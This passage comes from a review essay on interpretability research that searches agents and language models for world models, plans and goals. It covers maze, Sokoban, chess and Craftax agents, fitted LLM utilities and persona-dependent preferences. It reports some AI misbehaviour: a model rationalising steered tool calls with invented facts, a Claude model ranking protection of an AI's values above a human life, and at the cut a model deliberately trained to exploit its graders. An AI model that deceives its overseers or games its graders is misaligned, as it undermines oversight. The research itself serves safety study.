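For δ = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.21 / 5), or about 0.20, with ten attempts and about 0.02 with 1,000. Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of the number of subgoals, which is 2N + 1. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole set of transition probabilities. Even an agent that often fails must have learned them accurately if it meets the standard on long enough goals.

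The agent can still miss rare events. If a step had a 1% chance of landing the agent on the wrong tile, the best bet over ten attempts would be that this never happens, so the estimated chance would be zero.

A second theorem shows that none of this holds for agents that care only about the next step. Any choice such an agent makes would also be ideal in a world where all actions had the same effects. In that world p could be anything, so p can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

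The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.17 for agents with 500 steps of experience and short goals to 0.03 for agents with 10,000 steps and long goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment shows only that the extraction works. It doesn't show that an agent built without such a model would acquire one.

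The theorem shows that the information exists, but not where the agent stores it or whether the agent plans with it. A giant table listing the right move for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable network's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine its choices. However, the extraction combines the agent's choices for many different goals, and the activations in any one run only have to determine one choice. The value 0.7 might never appear in them, just as the fixed thermostat's target of 20 degrees stayed in its weights. A probe could therefore fail to find the information in an agent that provably has it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state.

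### Probing learned simulators

Some networks are built explicitly to simulate an environment. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced IRIS, which turns each frame of a video game into tokens and trains a transformer to predict what comes next. An agent can then practise inside the simulation. DIAMOND instead uses a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise.

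Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed both simulators on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and the score. Nonlinear probes improved R² by at most 0.06, so the representations were close to linear. When Zhang shifted the activations along the probes' directions, the simulators' predictions changed correspondingly, with a correlation above 0.95.

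The correlation is good evidence that the simulators use the information the probes read, but it doesn't show that they respond correctly. If the predicted ball always moved half as far as the ball was shifted, the correlation would be perfect even though the predictions were wrong. A harder test would move the ball into the paddle's path and check whether the simulator makes it bounce.

Software for such tests is becoming available. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that splits a simulator into two parts, one that represents the current state and one that predicts the next. Researchers can use it to edit an activation and replay the simulated future. The only full demonstration so far uses I-JEPA, a network that takes no actions, so it doesn't show how well the toolkit can examine what an agent expects its actions to do.

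### A decoded state is not a causal model

"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use it for models that predict dynamics, for learned simulators, and for models that generate observations and actions together. Most of the probes described here recovered only the state of the world at one moment, such as the positions of the discs, the taxi or the ball.

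Othello-GPT also represents some changes to the board. Linear probes could identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, and removing that signal for one disc shifted the predicted moves towards those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. But this signal only records what the latest move did, and a model of dynamics must also predict what other moves would do.

The taxi model provides better evidence of dynamics. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. Because the researchers had chosen the starting point, the model could not have copied the answer from the route in its prompt.

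A world model can have accurate dynamics and still leave out causes. Suppose a lamp and a light sensor always switch on in the same time step. An agent could predict both perfectly and pursue any goal involving them without representing which one controls the other. The difference matters when somebody tapes over the sensor, because the lamp goes out only if the sensor controls it.

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. The two possible models of the medical AI likewise agreed about every patient in training but disagreed about what the second drug would do.

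A probe that reads the lamp and the sensor correctly at every moment can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would have to change the network's representation of the sensor from on to off and check whether the network predicts that the lamp goes out. They would then have to change the representation of the lamp and check the prediction for the sensor. Similarly, a network might represent both that someone has pressed an off-switch and that the system is shutting down, but it would need to represent the causal link between them to predict that disabling the switch would keep the system running.

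## Can the goal of a small trained agent be read and changed?

Agents that learn simple games by reinforcement learning are a useful test of whether a search can find goals, because their developers wrote the reward and know what training encouraged. The developers still have to find out what the agent learned to pursue, since it may be something that merely accompanied the reward.

### One activation that moves the cheese

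In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. Another group had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

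Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the walking distance. If the agent were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, only the walking distance should matter. They concluded that the network pursues at least two goals, and that nearby cheese triggers one of them.

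The researchers found traces of the cheese goal by looking at the activations, without training a probe. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

Activation patching showed that the network uses these channels. When the researchers replaced all 11 with their values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. With values from a different maze that had the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. The difference was smaller in a broader test that covered every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the channels shifted the probabilities of the agent's moves by an average of 1.26% when the replacement values came from mazes with the cheese in a random position,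 and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same position. Replacing 11 other channels, picked at random, shifted the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese channels therefore affect the agent's moves more than most channels do, but they also seem to carry information besides the cheese's position.

The most striking experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768. Setting one value in one cheese channel to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path:

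P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These figures make the edits look more effective than they were. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete the path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The edits were least effective at directing the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in other ways.

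Mini and colleagues also computed a contrast direction by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this direction made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a direction for the top-right corner, adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. The cheese direction is better interpreted as representing that cheese is present at a location than as measuring how much the agent wants it, which should work both ways. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a direction from one maze seemed to work in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

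The paper calls these representations "retargetable". They contain information about a target that the network uses to choose its moves, but the edits changed only the target's apparent location, and the agent still approached whatever the channels marked.

### Plans in Sokoban

An agent in a maze can turn back after a wrong step, so it has little need to plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent has no built-in planner or model of the game. Its network carries activations from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move.

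The researchers trained linear probes on each layer's 32 activations for each square. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than control probes trained on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

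These routes changed as the network ran. In some levels the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the decoded routes matched its later moves more and more closely. The agent also solved more levels with this extra time. The board stayed the same during the pause, so an agent that only reacted to the board would have no obvious reason to improve.

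To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. In one set of levels the choice was between routes for the agent, and in the other between routes for a box. Success rates are in per cent, with random vectors of similar size as a control:

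| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The gap is good evidence that the agent uses the plans. Random vectors also redirected the agent about 30% of the time, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so a single successful redirection would have been weak evidence without the control.

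These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still got every box onto a target.

### Looking for the score

A planner also needs some way of preferring one plan to another, and that preference is closer to a goal than the plan is. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, described a programme for finding it by building toy networks with known rewards inside them, checking whether probes could find those rewards, and then trying the successful probes on more realistic agents. Garriga-Alonso came to consider the first toy networks unrealistic because it was so easy to find how they planned. The next test agent was a network that had learned Sokoban from reward alone.

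Garriga-Alonso expected such a network to contain several candidate plans, each with a number for how good it was. In an interview with Filan, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, he said that even someone who understood little else about the network might find the step that compares these numbers and picks the best plan. Setting the numbers to zero might then prevent the network from pursuing long-term goals.

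The Sokoban agent didn't match this description. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a probe failed to find a value for each plan, but doesn't rule out that the agent searches with some other measure. By the time of the interview, Garriga-Alonso suspected that his original idea of what planning looks like was wrong. He also thought shard theory was probably more right than wrong, and expected trained networks to contain extra drives, such as a preference for moving to the right.

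*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how the agent can work without one score per plan. In a version trained on 10-by-10 boards, 59 of the 96 channels store planned moves, so researchers can read the plan without a probe. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box moves changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing with a probe.

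The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Path strength therefore acts partly as a score, but it is spread over many squares and channels. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent more capable. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

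This account also suggests that the goal is in the weights. Some weights start paths next to the targets and others stop the paths there, and the network's goal of putting boxes on targets may consist entirely of these weights. If so, making the agent push boxes into corners instead would require changing them, because no activation specifies the goal.

Garriga-Alonso told Filan about a maze-solving network that plans in an even simpler way, by filling in dead ends. It turns every square with walls on three sides into a wall, and repeats this until only the route from the agent to its destination is left. The procedure works for any destination, so its target is easy to change, but it is still tied to one kind of goal. It would be useless to an agent whose goal was to visit every dead end, because it starts by erasing them.

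### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not.

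For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. The important square was the destination of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

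Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, depending heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke another version of Leela into more readable features and found that those supporting different candidate moves work largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and an immediate checkmate only 28.8%. The paper traced the low probability for checkmate to features that put too much weight on defence.

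Such conflicts are common in puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran each layer's activations through Leela's output stage to see which move that layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked, since probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

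Leela's developers trained a second output to predict the result of the game. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A researcher who labelled this output "the goal" would therefore have expected the network to prefer the correct move to the one it played.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the network to override solutions. They computed a direction that made the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then steered against it just before the final layers. This recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 it had solved before.

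This steering comes closer than the maze and Sokoban edits to changing an agent's preferences, because it shifts the balance between caution and attack. However, with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. So the steering must do more than remove an override, and may simply make the network play more aggressively.

Another search of a chess network found no plan. *Visualizing neural network planning* describes training a decoder to turn activations into a board position, then applying it to the intermediate layers in the hope that the network stores imagined positions in the same format as the real one. The method worked on a network that counts the living cells after a few steps of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The decoded grids had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.93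 with the true ones, depending on the set-up. On a chess network modelled on AlphaZero, the decoder mostly produced boards with pieces added or removed seemingly at random, and only occasionally showed valid queen moves.

Either the network was not planning or the decoder failed to detect its plan. The post leans towards the second explanation, because a plan such as "attack the kingside" need not specify where every piece goes. The results on Leela make that explanation more plausible, since information about a future move was concentrated on particular squares and the researchers found it without decoding a whole future board. But Leela is a different network, so its results don't show which explanation is right for this one. The Game of Life test couldn't show that either, because that network predicts what will happen without choosing anything.

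### Looking for goals in the weights

If training determines an agent's goal, the goal may be stored in the weights. In one early attempt to isolate it, a researcher trained an agent on one reward until it had learned its environment well, then on a different reward, hoping that the change in the weights would mostly be a change of goal. Ideally the two rewards would have been unrelated, but the researcher later admitted not taking enough care over this. The second round of training also changed the agent's habits, and perhaps its model of the environment, and the method could not separate these changes from the change of goal.

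The researcher then subtracted the change from the first agent and retrained it briefly on the first reward to repair the damage. If the change had captured a goal, the agent should now have avoided whatever the second reward favoured, but it showed no visible sign of this. This could happen if, for example, the pull of a gem is max(0, w) and training raises w from 0 to 2. Subtracting the same change from the original agent makes w equal to −2, so the pull is still 0 and the agent ignores the gem instead of avoiding it. Training copies on many different second rewards and averaging the changes might help by cancelling out the irrelevant parts, but the researcher had not tested this.

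In *Searching for Goals*, Bush looked in both places, inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Craftax rewards a long series of achievements, such as gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters, so Bush thought it might encourage long-range reasoning that the agent could direct at one subgoal after another.

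Linear probes predicted the agent's likely subgoals accurately, but so did probes given only the game's observations. The surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probe result is weak evidence for this, since a network might represent a goal that is also obvious from its input. The failed steering is stronger evidence, though it covers only the subgoals Bush tested.

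Changing weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as one for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. He then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

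Changing a few hundred weights redirected the agent, but it seemed to have separate sets of weights for separate goals, rather than the single replaceable goal that Wentworth hoped for. Bush also had to train a copy of the agent on each goal before he could transplant that goal, so the method can't specify a new goal directly. He thinks the transplants probably strengthened reflexes, such as attacking a cow when one is in view. On his reading, the agent's reflexes can be partly redirected, but it has no redirectable long-range reasoning.

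### How separable these goals are

The evidence for a separable goal is strongest for a target's location. Editing one number can send the maze agent somewhere else, and the dead-end filler works with any destination. But researchers have not found a similar way to control what makes something a target. In the Sokoban agent, this seems to depend on weights scattered through the planning process, and in the Craftax agent, on different weights for different goals.

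Defenders of retargeting can reply that the maze and Sokoban agents did not need to store their goals in a replaceable form, because their goals never changed. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that receives its goal as an input. The agent represents places and goals as vectors and moves towards places whose vectors resemble the goal's. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent often made a detour to it, even on runs where it also reached the real goal. Its designers built in the separate goal vector, so this agent shows what a separable goal would look like, but not that ordinary training produces one.

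The Craftax result is harder to dismiss because its agent had to pursue many subgoals in turn. The argument for general-purpose search predicts that such an agent would hold its current subgoal in its activations, so the failure to steer the agent counts against that prediction, at least for a small network. A better test would train an agent to follow instructions for many kinds of goals but leave one kind out. Researchers would then try to write a goal of the missing kind into the agent's activations. If the agent pursued that goal nearly as well as an agent trained on it, they would have found a goal that can be replaced.

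## Can a language model's goal be read from its activations?

The maze, Sokoban and Craftax agents each learned one game from a reward their developers had written. A language model learns from a huge range of text and then from further rounds of training, and every prompt can give it a new task. A search of its activations might therefore find a prompted goal, an upcoming action or a lasting goal. A prompted goal is a target stated in the current prompt. An upcoming action is what the model is about to do. A lasting goal would influence the model's choices across many tasks, even if no prompt mentioned it. Most safety concerns are about lasting goals, but most successful readings so far have been of prompted goals and upcoming actions.

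### A model told to reach a square

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Project Telos, tested a language model on mazes drawn in text. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In each maze, "#" is a wall, "A" is the model's position and "G" is the goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid before every move, so the researchers could compute the best moves and compare its choices with them.

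They recorded activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, after the grid and before the reasoning. They then trained probes to predict from an activation and a square's coordinates whether that square was the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The hidden-layer probe correctly labelled the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but did worse on walls. It often labelled the goal's neighbours as the goal too, though its top prediction for the goal was still less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

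Much of the gap between the probes may come from the design of the linear probe, though Arghal and colleagues take it as a sign that the model stores the grid non-linearly. Even if two activations held the goal's row and column exactly, the linear probe could not check whether they matched the square in question, because it can only add up weighted inputs. On any one grid, it can divide the squares into at most five straight-edged blocks, one per label, so it could not reproduce a maze however the network stored it. A fairer comparison would train a separate linear probe for each square, as researchers did with Othello-GPT.

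After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next action.

### Whether the model acts on the decoded map

If a decoded map puts the goal too far to the left, a step to the left may be sensible given the model's false belief. Arghal and colleagues therefore computed the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

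But the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the decoded map had captured the model's beliefs, it should have predicted the moves better than the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid size.

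The researchers blame the step that reduces each blurred map to a single position for the agent and a single position for the goal. When they allowed three or more candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid. However, each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as right. The 57.9% figure also needs a comparison with maps that contain random errors of the same size. In open space, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so moving the goal slightly will make some wrong moves count as right by chance.

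The study's other decoder, used to look for plans, was a small transformer that read the activations of three tokens and predicted the next ten moves all at once. This made it harder for the decoder to produce a route by extending its own first guess. The best version got the first move right 66.5% of the time with activations from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% with activations from before it. For longer sequences, activations from before the reasoning worked better. With them, the decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

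A decoder this powerful might solve the maze itself instead of reading the model's plan. To check, the researchers compared decoders with one, two and four layers, expecting larger ones to do better if they were solving mazes. The four-layer decoder didn't consistently beat the two-layer one. This is some evidence that the decoders weren't solving mazes, but a larger decoder may also have overfitted its 3,000 training runs. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, because routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that knew only the first move could beat it by repeating that move.

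### Why the patching result leaves the causal claim open

To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move. They copied activations from one run into the other, a method called patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they patched the grid tokens or the tokens the probes had read. Patching all layers at once did change it. When the best move was the same in both grids, patching didn't change the model's move in any of 144 cases, so the procedure wasn't simply breaking the model.

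Neither the failed edits nor the successful ones show whether the model uses the decoded map. A transformer can hold the same information at many layers and tokens, so an edit that replaces one copy may fail because the others remain. The successful edits replaced every layer's activations at the grid's tokens. That is much like giving the model the other grid, which would change its move whether or not it uses the decoded map. Better evidence would be an edit that changed only the decoded goal and sent the model to the new square. Edits of this kind have worked on Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

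Even that edit would concern only the location of a prompted goal. Every prompt told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, so G and the target were always on the same square. A researcher could separate them by keeping the grid fixed and changing the instruction, so that the target was sometimes G and sometimes another symbol.

The model may have been drawn to something that the prompt didn't ask for. In some mazes the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth collecting. They didn't look for this attraction in the activations. If they had found it there, they might have learned more about the effects of training than they could from the position of G.

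### A decision that precedes the written reasoning

A model's upcoming action can be decoded before it starts writing out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool, such as a weather service, to answer a request. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the first word of reasoning. Given one request that led to a tool call and one that didn't, the probes scored the first higher more than 90% of the time, for both models on both sets of test questions.

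The early reading agreed with one taken at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The model may have already decided by the early reading, but a probe could also do well by detecting how well the tools matched the request, since some requests came with no tools and others with tools that clearly didn't fit.

The researchers also computed a contrast direction between the two kinds of request and steered with it. These are the percentages of decisions that changed at the greatest strength they tried, out of 100 requests in each case:

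| Model | Test questions | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction for an unrelated true-or-false decision changed none. The tool direction therefore affects the choice. But the researchers kept adding this direction while the model read the request and wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the early activations alone determined the choice.

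A model's written reasoning can be a poor check on what is read from its activations, because the reasoning often rationalized the change that steering caused. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that the reasoning contained invented facts or wishes that justified the call.

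None of this identifies a goal. The probe would give the same reading whether the model calls a weather service because the user wants a forecast, because training rewarded tool calls, or because its goal is to appear helpful.

### Fitting a scale of preferences

Researchers looking for something more lasting have turned to preferences that no prompt specifies. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility, a score for how much the model favours an outcome. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

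P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose that x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. If the last figure is right for a pair that played no part in the fitting, the preferences are coherent in the sense that matters here.

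The larger models fit this pattern better. Fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the models represent utilities. The result shows that the information can be decoded, but they did not test whether editing the representations changes the models' preferences. They changed preferences by fine-tuning and left such edits for future work.

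A probe might also predict utilities from what a description is about. Nearly anyone reading "you save a child from terminal illness" could guess that a model would rate it highly. This concern came up in the discussion of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early account of a later probing project. A probe on a separate text-encoding model did almost as well as one on the activations of a language model before its assistant training.

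### Preferences that don't motivate

A model with a goal should also act to bring about the outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models picked their highest-utility option in free-form answers just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used a harder test. It first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted their preferences between new pairs of outcomes with an average accuracy of 94%. The models were then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

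Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written when the researchers urged the model to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better entries and the judges could recognize them. The models did respond to harmful consequences, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated consequence.

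This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a goal that the model will work towards, but the preferences may still have effects. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Biased advice can do harm even if the model puts no extra effort into its tasks.

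How preferences are measured also affects how well they predict behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from choices with uncertain consequences, and these described later actions much better than stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to a model's answers to questions to predict its choices in the last round of several games, when it had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself, which is where a selfish goal should be visible.

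Fitted utilities also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices during different writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script) and with no writing task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, compared with none when it had no writing task. The model may have been predicting what such an essay should argue, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a change in preference.

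### A direction that follows the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran the causal test that *Utility Engineering* lacked. They fitted utilities to models' choices between tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B, higher than with a text encoder.

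In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other made the model choose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction therefore has a causal role in Gemma's choice between tasks, which the Telos probes could not show for the maze.

The direction still doesn't look like a lasting goal, because its readings depend on the character the model is playing. As an ordinary assistant, Gemma had higher readings for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed, although the text encoder's readings kept the same order. Steering with the assistant's direction also controlled the other characters' choices. The direction seems to represent something like "the current character would choose this".

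The sharing between characters is only partial. The assistant's probe predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of their variation. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stayed the same under every character, which some would expect if one underlying agent played all the roles. They found no clear sign of any, but they tested only seven characters and could have missed a goal that doesn't affect choices between everyday tasks.

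### Goals that persist

Prompted goals can last a long time without becoming part of the model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models told to maximise profits in a simulated stock market usually kept that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, they often continued with the wrong goal. In both cases, the models pursued the goal implied by the text in front of them.

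Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that steering a model can affect its choices after the steering stops. They built a contrast direction from passages describing good and bad feelings. They then had a model read its own descriptions of two meaningless "zones" and steered it only during the passages about one of them. With the steering off, they asked which zone it would rather continue in. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored activations from earlier tokens could have caused the difference.

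In OLMo-2-32B, this effect was nearly absent before assistant training and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. Training had apparently taught the model to favour options with a positive internal mark. That tendency carries over to new situations and resembles one part of a goal, the link from evaluation to choice. The effect doesn't show which outcomes the model marks as good without a researcher's help, and the mark lasted for only one conversation.

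To identify a lasting goal, researchers would need a reading of the activations that predicts the model's choices in unrelated tasks, when it plays different characters, and when prompts never mention the target. Editing those activations should change all these choices in the same direction, and the model should give up something else to reach the target. No study described here comes close to meeting all these conditions. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because an ordinary model may not have a lasting goal. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by planting an objective in a model, because they then know what the search should find.

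## Can activations be turned into text that reveals a hidden objective?

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and challenged teams of auditors to find it. Other researchers have since used the same model to test methods that translate activations into text.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

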